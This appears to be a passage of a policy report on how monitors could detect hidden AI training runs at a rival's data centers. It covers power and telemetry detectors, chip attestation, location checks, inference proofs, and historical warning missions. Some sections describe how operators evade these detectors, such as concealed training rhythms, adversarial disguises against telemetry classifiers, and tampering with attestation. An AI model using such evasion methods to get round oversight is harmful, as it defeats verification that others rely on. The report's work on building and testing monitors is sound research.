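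The researchers also simulated operators who knew exactly how the detector worked and tried to avoid it. The strongest concealment they tested hid training in as many as 73 percent of the five-minute windows. It worked much less well over longer periods, because the detector needed only a modest number of suspicious windows to flag a run. The detector flagged 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 percent would probably have escaped detection however long monitoring continued.

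In a small experiment with a real model, concealing the training also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by about 93 percent. If that also held for frontier models, a 30-day run would take about 58 days on the same chips, giving rivals more time to notice it in some other way. But the model in the experiment had only 30 million parameters, so the increase at frontier scale could be quite different.

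### How far to trust the simulation

The simulated training is fairly well supported. Ko and Zhu took their figures from published measurements of chips and data centers, although they could not check the resulting site model against detailed private records. The simulated inference is less well supported, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves from published descriptions of how the software works and have not compared it with measured power use. The false-alarm rates depend mainly on the simulated inference, so a real site could produce many more false alarms than the simulated one. Monitors would have to record the real site's normal work for some time to find out.

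Activities other than training can also have a steady rhythm. A company might run a large batch of similar inference jobs overnight, or use a group of servers only to read users' prompts, and either could produce a cycle like that of training. Equipment can cause oscillations too. Kimpson and colleagues measured oscillations of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second from the power-management system of one A100, an older Nvidia chip. The cycle in Dominion's record falls in the same range.

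The overlap between training and power-management signals may matter less at a large site. The power use of chips that train together rises and falls in unison, so the signal from 10,000 of them should be about 10,000 times as large as from one. Their power-management systems act independently, so the fluctuations they cause partly cancel out, and the combined signal should be only about 100 times as large. A monitor would still need a list of known rhythms for each building, and access to the equipment to compile it.

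A larger problem for early warning is that many of the most important sites train models all the time. The simulated detector distinguishes sites that mainly train models from sites that mainly run inference. At a company's main training site, it would detect training almost every day, and an ordinary run might look the same as the one a rival fears. The detector would work best at sites where the host had declared only inference. At one such site, the 10,000-chip chatbot site in the earlier example, an alarm within a day would leave about two days to respond.

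The gain is smaller when the assessment is slow. In the earlier 90-day example, detecting the run on day 1 instead of day 6 would move the end of the slow schedule from day 105 to day 100, still ten days too late. And a site whose models did AI research entirely through inference might never produce the rhythm.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A monitor can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. Scher and Thiergart described this approach in 2024. Kimpson tested it on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

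The program learned only from the chip's idle time and two kinds of inference work, reading prompts and writing answers. On the test day, Kimpson inserted bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor found all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That count includes 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on, probably from the previous burst. Since a dangerous run would last for days, even a far slower monitor would be fast enough.

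The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time and spent just 28 minutes on declared inference. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but with so little data the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about six an hour for a single chip. At that rate, a site with 50 probes would have about 300 false alarms an hour, so the false-alarm rate during inference is the figure that most needs a longer test.

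An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. When the chip ran ordinary scientific calculations that nobody had declared, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to find out what caused an alarm, much as they do with a broken seal at a nuclear plant. The approach also requires the host to declare every kind of work in advance and let inspectors record it. That may be acceptable at a site that runs one stable service, but a company that changes its software every week would keep setting off alarms.

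The recordings of declared work also have to be right. If inspectors leave out one kind of work, the monitor may raise constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, so they will soon notice the omission. With other flaws, the monitor missed every hidden burst and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to work perfectly. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor flags it. One faulty version of the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of the known training, so this check would have exposed the fault at once, but it does not catch every kind of fault.

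### Estimating the amount of computing

Several of the proposed danger thresholds are numbers of operations, so it would help if a meter could count them. Every operation uses energy, and a site's total energy use might seem to reveal how many it performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much undeclared computing such a reading could rule out. They write the total energy as

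$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ the average energy that each kind of operation uses, and $E_0$ the energy that the machine uses for everything else. A meter gives only $E$. The other quantities can vary, so different amounts of computing can produce the same reading.

The energy a chip uses per operation varies with factors such as the precision of the numbers. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that even if a monitor could confirm the declared work and its number format, hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the chip's capacity could in theory go undetected. (The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the chip is faster in some others.) In test runs, they hid work equal to 0.41 times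 the chip's capacity.

If the monitor can also repeat the declared work on its own chips, the limit drops to 0.34, and if all the study's further conditions are also met, it drops to 0.059. But both figures assume that the monitor knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking this is ready for use. If the monitor doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1.

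The 10,000 chips in the earlier example can perform at most $10^{19}$ operations a second. Undeclared work using 0.41 of that capacity would reach $10^{24}$ operations in just under three days, about as fast as an ordinary training run there. At 0.059 of capacity, it would take about 20 days. These figures are only illustrations, because the study has no calculation for whole sites and its hidden operations did not train a model. Even the best case, 0.059, is about six times the 1 percent uncertainty in the earlier comparison with nuclear accounting. A power meter is therefore much better at showing that a site is training than at showing whether the run has crossed a limit.

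### Heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling measurements contain some of the same information. If water carries the heat away, the amount is

$Q = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$

with $\dot{m}$ the mass of water flowing each second, $c$ the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and $\Delta T$ the rise in its temperature. A site that releases 100 megawatts into water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius needs about 2.4 tonnes of water a second. IAEA inspectors already use the same principle to measure the power of some research reactors. At a data center, it could provide a check on the electricity meters. If the meters recorded 60 megawatts and the water carried away 90, either an instrument would be faulty or the site would have a power source that the monitor did not know about.

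Heat is a much poorer guide to what the chips are doing. Water, metal and air take time to warm up and cool down, which evens out a one-second cycle. The average level of heat doesn't show whether the chips are doing training or inference either. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), a proposal for directing coolant to the chips that will need it, assumes a peak of 400 watts per chip for training and 250 for inference. At those figures, 10,000 chips doing training would give off 4 megawatts of heat, the same as 16,000 doing inference.

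The cooling system's own electricity use is an even less direct measure of computing. It also depends on the weather and the control settings, as *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) explains. Controls often let the temperature vary within a range before the equipment reacts, so computing can increase for a while before the cooling responds. On a hot afternoon, cooling power can rise even though the chips are doing the same work as in the morning.

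Nobody appears to have published a test of a detector that uses heat or cooling to tell training from inference. The cooling studies are about saving energy or helping grid planners. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert computing, list a thermal camera beside the rack as a possible sensor but leave it to future work. For now, coolant measurements look useful mainly as a slow, independent check on how much computing a site is doing.

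### What satellites can show

Epoch AI can infer a site's capacity from its cooling equipment because the host has to install enough for the hottest days and the heaviest use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts count cooling towers and chillers, which remove heat from the cooling system. At Colossus, a large xAI site in Memphis, the method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. But ordinary images do not show fan speed or cooling equipment installed indoors.

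Images are better for following construction. In April 2025 the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. Since a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, satellites can warn a rival about new capacity long before the first training run. They can also reveal changes at a finished site. Photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where permits covered 15, and a satellite could have shown them too.

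Thermal satellites come closer to measuring activity. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released one in December 2025 of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, which it said showed "near-real-time activity". The site uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, and the image shows where the heat escapes, in pixels 3.5 meters across. Such an image could probably show that a new building had started operating, or that a hall the host had declared empty was warm, but not what the computers inside were doing.

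The images are also too infrequent to capture a training rhythm. The European Space Agency gives a revisit time of one to two days for HotSat-1, SatVu's first satellite, whereas the simulated power detector needed two readings a second. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. That ranking seems right for declared sites, where inspectors could put a meter on the power cable.

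## What could the chips themselves report?

Some AI chips can sign a report about their own identity and software, and most constantly record how heavily they are being used. These reports can reach a monitor within seconds and contain details that a power meter outside the rack cannot measure. But a rival owns the machines and controls the building and most of the software in it, so the monitor needs a reason to believe the reports.

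### How a chip signs a report

Attestation uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The chip signs messages with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot forge one. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
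2. The monitor sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip computes a *measurement* of its state, usually a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the random number and returns both.
5. The monitor checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.

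The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. A valid signature proves only that someone used the secret key. To conclude that the report is true, the monitor must also assume that nobody has copied the key and that the chip's design is sound. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation therefore moves the monitor's trust to the chip's manufacturer.

### Four claims a report might support

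A monitor might want to know which chip is responding, where it is, what software it has loaded, and what work it has done. Basic attestation covers only the chip's identity and software.

| Claim | Evidence | Available in late 2026? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is | Signature and manufacturer's certificate | Yes, on some chips | Seconds |
| Where it is | Time a signal takes to reach the chip and return | Yes, for some Nvidia chips | Minutes to hours, if someone is watching |
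| What software it loaded | Signed measurement | Yes, on some chips | Seconds after each request |
| What work it did | Activity counters, repeated computations or mathematical proofs | Only in experiments and pilots | Seconds for counters, usually longer for the rest |

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting hosted by two research organizations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. It describes modern processors and some AI chips that can already prove that nobody has tampered with their code and that they have loaded the expected model. These features are typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Song adds that this kind of proof, called attestation, is not available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which is a large gap because both companies run very large AI sites.

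A signed software measurement could warn the monitor within minutes. Suppose the 10,000-chip chatbot site from the earlier example is allowed to load only one approved program, and the monitor queries every chip every ten minutes. If the host loaded a training program at midnight, the monitor would receive an unapproved measurement by 12:10. This works only if the approved program cannot train models. Many common AI programs can both train models and run inference, and their measurement is the same either way. Software updates would cause false alarms here too, unless the monitor approved them first.

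### Nvidia's location tool

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is far fewer than the estimated number of chips lost to the smuggling it is meant to stop. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

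According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the tool combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the delay helps. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

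$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. Beijing is about 4,350 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 29 milliseconds. An answer after 5 milliseconds would rule Beijing out. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

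The published accuracy figure for Nvidia's location tool is about 20 miles at best. It is an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) takes it from another outlet, Tech Times, and takes the number of chips from Nvidia's announcement and the description of the tool as anti-smuggling technology from Reuters. Light covers 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a small network delay greatly affects the result. The method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart or show who is renting a chip. Tech Times also warns, according to Voltgrid News, that Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it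 is not.

The data go to the chips' operators, who use them in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results in person. That would reduce conflicts of interest within the American system, but China would hardly consider an organization certified by a US agency neutral.

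Audits can establish where chips were, sometimes months later. If the same signals went continuously to a joint monitor, it could detect within hours that thousands of chips had stopped responding from a declared site. The chips might be on their way to a secret site, or the host might have switched them off for repairs. Inspectors at the declared site could find out which, and they could also notice chips being moved to a building next door. Location checks would therefore add most at declared sites without resident inspectors. They cannot reveal a training run on chips that haven't moved.

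### What a chip's counters reveal

Nvidia's chips continuously record how busy they are, mainly so that operators can manage them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these records could reveal training. Once a second, they read nine counters covering processor and memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving to and from the server. None of the counters shows the model's weights or training data.

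The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific computing and video processing, on nine models of Nvidia chip. A program learned to distinguish training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It was almost as accurate with only five seconds of data, making it one of the fastest methods anyone has tested. Rahman and Tajdari explain that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each weight. A developer can spread that extra work over a longer time but cannot avoid it.

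They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the program in response. The program was right 95.2 percent of the time on average when tested on unfamiliar disguises that did not exploit knowledge of its inner workings. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips together, which is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of them. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when a disguise's designers had studied an earlier version of the program and the disguise was new to the improved version.

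The program wrongly identified other work as training 3.06 percent of the time. If that rate applied to every 30-second period, a single chip doing only inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day. As with power readings, a monitor would do better to combine evidence from many minutes and many chips. That would still take far less than a day. However, the largest machines in the experiments had eight chips, so the error rate at a large site is unknown.

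The results also assume that the host, whose software reads the counters, has not falsified the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list three protections that a working system would need: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission to the monitor, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software. They cite Monfared and colleagues, who look for signs of training that remain useful even when neither the host nor the chip can be trusted.

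A monitor could partly remedy this by comparing the counters with an external power meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, checking a desktop computer's power readings against a smart plug during 49 kinds of work. A host that falsified the counters would then have to make them match the monitor's own meter.

### Why neither side would trust the other's chips

The Chinese government has already expressed suspicion of American chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator met with Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" in the company's AI chips. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited American experts who had supposedly revealed that the chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The accusation concerned the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

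Nvidia says its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends a US bill that would require location checks on advanced chips, and points out that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches. Neither statement is likely to reassure Beijing, because neither proves that a chip has no secret functions. Chinese officials could also note that Nvidia now openly offers a tool for checking where its chips are, although customers have to install it themselves.

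An American monitor at a Chinese site would have different worries. If the chips came from Huawei, a Chinese company would have created the keys that sign the reports. If they came from Nvidia, the monitor could trust the manufacturer more, but Chinese engineers might have had unsupervised physical access to the chips for years. Published findings show that people with such access can sometimes defeat a machine's attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed reports from inside a hostile state's data center would probably not be enough on their own.

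*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, advises against trying to design a chip that both sides would trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have sought mutually trusted electronics for three decades and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits, whereas an AI chip has billions of transistors.

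### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Cankaya proposes instead that each side use its own computers and have them check each other. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between the AI servers and the outside world. Each tap would hash the data and send only the hashes to the monitor. The hashes would commit the host to the data without revealing it, since anyone could later check whether a file matched its hash. The host would keep the original data and a record of the work the servers were doing at each time.

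The monitor would later choose some hashes at random. The host would have to send the matching data to a sealed computer room on its own site, where each side's computers would repeat the declared work. If the results matched, the monitor would learn little more than that the sample had passed. If the data were missing or did not match the hashes, the host would fail the check. If repeating the work gave a different result, the two sides would have to investigate.

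The monitor's computers in that room would see the host's secrets, so the host needs to know exactly what those computers send out. Cankaya proposes fiber-optic splitters, which use fused glass fibers to send the same light to two places. The splitters are simple enough for both sides to inspect under a microscope. The host would receive a copy of every message the monitor's devices sent and could compare it with its own calculation.

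How soon this would expose a secret run depends on how often the monitor checks. If the host gave a false account of 40 percent of the recorded hours, a random sample of six hours would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If the host lied about only 1 percent, the monitor would need to check about 300 hours for the same chance. With one check an hour, the monitor would probably discover a large run within a day, plus the time needed to repeat the work. But Cankaya mainly intends the checks for use after the fact, and wants to keep old records so that better software can examine them later. That would help a treaty body, but a warning system would need people and computers to run the checks around the clock.

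Innocent errors could also delay a warning. The same AI model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order each time. Researchers at the AViD workshop presented a prototype that deals with this. Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches, and Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the monitor treated every one as cheating. The two sides would need to agree on a procedure for finding the cause, and every hour it took would reduce the lead time.

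The taps would not capture all the data. Chips that train a model together exchange most of their data over much faster internal connections, which are expensive to tap. A training run that stayed within one group of servers might send little data outside that group. Cankaya therefore adds an account of how the servers used their time, optional checks of their memory, and physical security to make sure that no data bypasses the taps, so the warning system would depend on inspectors as well as electronics.

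Repeating the work can reveal what the AI was working on, which counters and power meters cannot show. In Cankaya's design, AI "inspector agents" in the sealed room could read the sampled work and report only whether it included a forbidden use, and the host could check what leaves the room. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed similar AI inspectors.

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of H200 chips. Amodo gives no results yet. The same article describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100s and publishes its findings, including failures. These projects are very small compared with a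 site that has hundreds of thousands of chips, but they should show whether the equipment works in practice. Cankaya's goal is a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

### The cost of mathematical proof

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The host's computer would produce a file showing that a particular model had given a particular answer, and anyone could check the file without seeing the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports on the most prominent attempt so far. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model.

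Producing a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song gives a range of 71 to 93 and specifies that the comparison is with the stage at which a model reads its input. If the lower figure applied to all its work, a site using 10,000 chips for inference would need another 720,000 to prove everything it did. Proving one randomly chosen answer in a thousand would add only about 7 percent to the GPU time.

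Individual proofs are reasonably fast. One H100 can process about 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds to prove. Checking the proof takes another 17 seconds on an ordinary server. The host must also spend about 39 minutes preparing each new model.

FlashProve can leave an honest host unable to produce a proof, which could matter in a dispute. Song explains that FlashProve proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies normally use a different number format, and the two versions can sometimes give different answers. Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks samples of the computation in its original format, but at its default settings a host could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. *Sable* (2026) describes another system, suitable only for models whose weights are already public,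 because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

For early warning, the bigger limitation is that a proof covers only the work the host chooses to prove. The chatbot site could prove every answer it gave while training a dangerous model on its remaining chips. Song notes that the proofs in FlashProve-Next do not show which chip did the work, so a monitor could not use them to account for every chip's time. They would be more useful to a treaty inspector checking that a company is still running the model that evaluators tested.

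Some researchers at the AViD workshop are trying to develop proofs of other facts, including how much computation a developer used for training. Such a proof would normally arrive after the training run ended. A host could instead agree to prove every day that its training had stayed below a limit. A missed deadline would then give its rival a reason to ask questions during the run.

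## Who could be trusted to do the monitoring?

A monitor of declared data centers would need the competence to tell a suspicious training run from ordinary work, and access to the buildings, the meters and, for some questions, the software. It would need enough independence that neither government could change its findings, and enough discretion to keep the host's trade secrets confidential. It would also need the authority to raise an alarm without permission from the host or from a committee on which the host has a vote.

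It is hard to have all five at once. Most of the people who understand frontier training best work, or recently worked, for the companies that a monitor would watch. Giving the monitor wider access exposes more secrets, and if it keeps those secrets, the recipient of a warning cannot fully verify it.

Governments have tried to solve this problem for military warning. Americans watched two mountain passes in the Sinai desert for nearly four years, and both Egypt and Israel came to accept their reports. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to run a missile-warning center together in Moscow, but never opened it.

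### American civilians in the Sinai

After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli troops still occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. The Giddi and Mitla passes were the main route across it for large armored forces, and Israel had an electronic listening station at Giddi. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the bargaining over the passes. In March 1975 Israel's defense minister, Shimon Peres, objected that Israel needed 12 hours of warning and that the proposed withdrawal would leave it only six. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, refused to let Israel keep the station, but said in June that he might accept an American presence there.

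Under the agreement of September 1975, Israel withdrew from the passes but kept using its station. Egypt got a station of its own facing the Israeli lines, and the United States paid $13 million for it. American civilians would watch the passes for both countries.

The Sinai Field Mission started work on February 22, 1976, a month after construction began. It had 200 to 300 sensors in four fields around the entrances to the passes. Most detected vibrations in the ground, and later additions picked up sound, metal or the weight of a vehicle on the road. When a sensor went off, operators at three watch stations looked for the cause with binoculars, a telescope or night-vision equipment, while patrols and later a camera covered the fourth field. If the operators saw a violation, a State Department officer sent the same teletype message to the Israeli government, the Egyptian defense ministry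 and the United Nations at the same time. The message could arrive within five minutes, and neither government could soften it before the other had a copy.

The agreement allowed up to 200 Americans. Most worked for E-Systems, a Dallas electronics company, under a small group of diplomats. Congress, wary of another military entanglement so soon after the fall of Saigon, barred serving military and intelligence staff from operating the system. The sensors were unclassified and their radio signals unencrypted, so neither side had to wonder whether the equipment was doing something secret.

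On an average day the sensors went off 200 times. Many of these activations came from permitted traffic (about 6,000 vehicles a month drove through the fields), low-flying aircraft, gazelles and camels. Rodents set off others by gnawing on connectors. By January 1980, when the system shut down, there must have been nearly 290,000 activations. The mission reported 90 violations, about one for every 3,200 activations. Israel committed 67, Egypt 2, unidentified aircraft 19 and unidentified people 2. All were minor, and a joint commission with a UN chairman settled them.

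A count of 67 to 2 might have convinced Israel that the Americans were biased. Vannoni attributes part of the imbalance to geography, since the sensors were close to Israel's lines and well away from Egypt's. The mission also took care to treat the two countries alike, even in where it bought supplies and where its staff spent their leave. Early on, it helped by quickly explaining the noise when Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed. Some operators later recalled that both sides had tested the system to see how well and how fairly it worked.

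The mission also inspected the two listening stations, which contained secrets. A State Department officer stood at each gate day and night, and a team with access to the whole station made spot checks about once a month. The team could determine only whether a station held forbidden military equipment, not how capable its listening devices were. On the first inspection, the team found several weapons at the Israeli station, which were gone when it returned three days later. A data center's host would like similar terms, but inspectors there would need to determine what the equipment is doing, which they could not do without examining it.

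Some observers doubted that the sensors mattered much. The GAO concluded in 1977 that the surveillance and reporting were less important than the presence of Americans. The Defense Department had advised that far fewer people could operate the sensors remotely, but the US government wanted a visible commitment. Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, thought the mission added very little security and its equipment was old-fashioned. Vannoni answers that simple, proven equipment was easier for both sides to understand and trust.

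The GAO's view is more worrying for AI monitoring, because it implies that the mission worked largely thanks to a powerful outsider whose help Egypt and Israel both wanted. No outsider has that kind of influence over both the United States and China.

### The joint center in Moscow

By the late 1990s Russia's network of missile-warning satellites and radars had gaps, and American officials feared that Russia might mistake a harmless launch for an attack. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share warning data. A trial went well around New Year 2000, when many people worried that the date change would disrupt computers. According to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, 18 Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary center in Colorado. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the permanent Joint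 Data Exchange Center would cost $7 million and be complete by June 2001.

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement on June 4, 2000, and its text appears in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000). The center would have an American head and a Russian head with equal rights, and the two countries would split the cost. Each country would report the time, place, direction and general type of the launches it detected, in near real time if possible. They would exchange only processed data, without revealing which sensor had detected a launch.

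The negotiators postponed deciding what taxes would apply to the center and who would pay for any damage. Design work could go ahead, but construction could not begin until agreements on liability were in force. In 2001 a fire cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites, for up to four days by some accounts. The center was meant for this sort of emergency, but the Arms Control Association's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* (2001) reported that the project was still stalled over taxes and liability. Steinbruner writes that the building was abandoned and that local teenagers reportedly drank there.

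Wider political disputes did the center as much damage. Talks had already stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. George W. Bush's administration, which was keener on missile defense and less interested in working with Russia, then put the project under review. In late 2006 the two governments settled similar tax and liability disputes over another project, which raised hopes for the center. But two Russian officials soon linked it to an American plan to station ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (2007). Moscow did not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country that was building defenses nearby. The agreement's initial ten-year term ended in June 2010. That same month, Presidents Obama and Medvedev were still promising to work on sharing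 launch data, according to Collina's *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (2010).

Even an open center might not have reassured anyone. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, called the plan ineffective because Russia might not believe American data, and recommended helping Russia improve its own satellites instead. Steinbruner argues that reassurance would be strongest if both sides shared all their sensor data immediately and interpreted it the same way. Every filter or delay leaves more room for suspicion. The planned reports did not include uncertainty estimates, so Russia would have struggled to compare them with its own sensor data.

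A more modest arrangement did open after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes them as an always open, secure channel for messages about arms control. Each country has its own center at home, so neither had to import equipment into a shared building or station officers there, and the disputes that stopped the Moscow project had less chance to arise. But the centers carry what the two governments choose to tell each other, which is much less than a monitor would report.

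### Five possible monitors

The table is a rough judgment, since nobody has tried any of these arrangements at data centers on behalf of rival states.

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Discretion | Alarm without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rivals jointly | High | Each gets what it gives | None, though the biases are opposed | Poor, since each inspector serves a competitor | Only if each team can report home alone |
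| A third state | Still to be built up | By invitation | Good if both rivals consider it neutral | Good if it has no frontier developers | Possible, but its allies may press it |
| An international agency | Still to be built up | By treaty, though a host can refuse | Fair, but powerful members have influence | Uncertain, with staff from many countries | Doubtful if a board must act first |
| A non-governmental technical body | High for AI models | By agreement with the host | Weak if one rival's laws govern it | Good record with some companies | Only as its contract allows |
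| Instruments that report to both sides | Narrow | Continuous once installed | High if both sides can examine them | Depends on the data sent | Automatic |

The MIRI draft treaty is the most detailed published plan for joint monitoring by the rivals. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body coordinate verification under the council led by the United States and China. They would also support each country's separate efforts to check on the other. They want few members on the council so that it can change the rules quickly. The main attraction of joint monitoring is that governments tend to believe their own inspectors. An American official who doubted a UN report about a Chinese site might accept the same report from an American who worked there.

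However, joint decisions give the host a veto. The commission overseeing the Moscow center would have had 30 days to agree on an issue before passing it to the two governments. The 10,000-chip site in the earlier example could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP ten times over in that period, so the host's delegates could block a timely warning by asking for another meeting. To prevent this, each team would need the right to alert its own government immediately. That would work, but it would put two national monitors in one building, one employed by the host and the other by its rival.

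A third state might find it easier to keep the host's secrets. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia help develop ways to verify an AI agreement. Australia has no frontier developers to protect, and none that could profit from a rival's methods. It also has relevant experience from the nuclear test ban. When talks stalled in 1996 because any single state could block the text, Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the facilities that monitor for nuclear tests, the third most of any country. The proposal is to fund a research program run jointly by Australia's nuclear safeguards office and its AI Safety Institute, and to test methods such as power monitoring in working data centers, of which Australia has 160.

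The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body instead of as the sole monitor. Having no frontier developers is an advantage for Australia, but it also means that fewer people there have managed a frontier training run. Its AI Safety Institute received only 29.9 million Australian dollars for four years and will conduct joint evaluations with Anthropic, an American company that Chinese officials might not consider a neutral source of expertise. The proposal also concerns compliance with a cap on computing, and a state that is good at checking records may not have staff ready to give Beijing urgent warnings about an ally at any hour.

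Many writers would rather have an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor countries' own rules. It would develop in five phases, starting with evaluations of frontier models and reaching trial inspections of data centers only in the last. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists other functions the agency could copy from the IAEA, including safety standards and an emergency response system. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. An agency could do such audits, so neither rival would have to accept the other's word. But audits usually examine past work, so early warning would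 also need a faster service.

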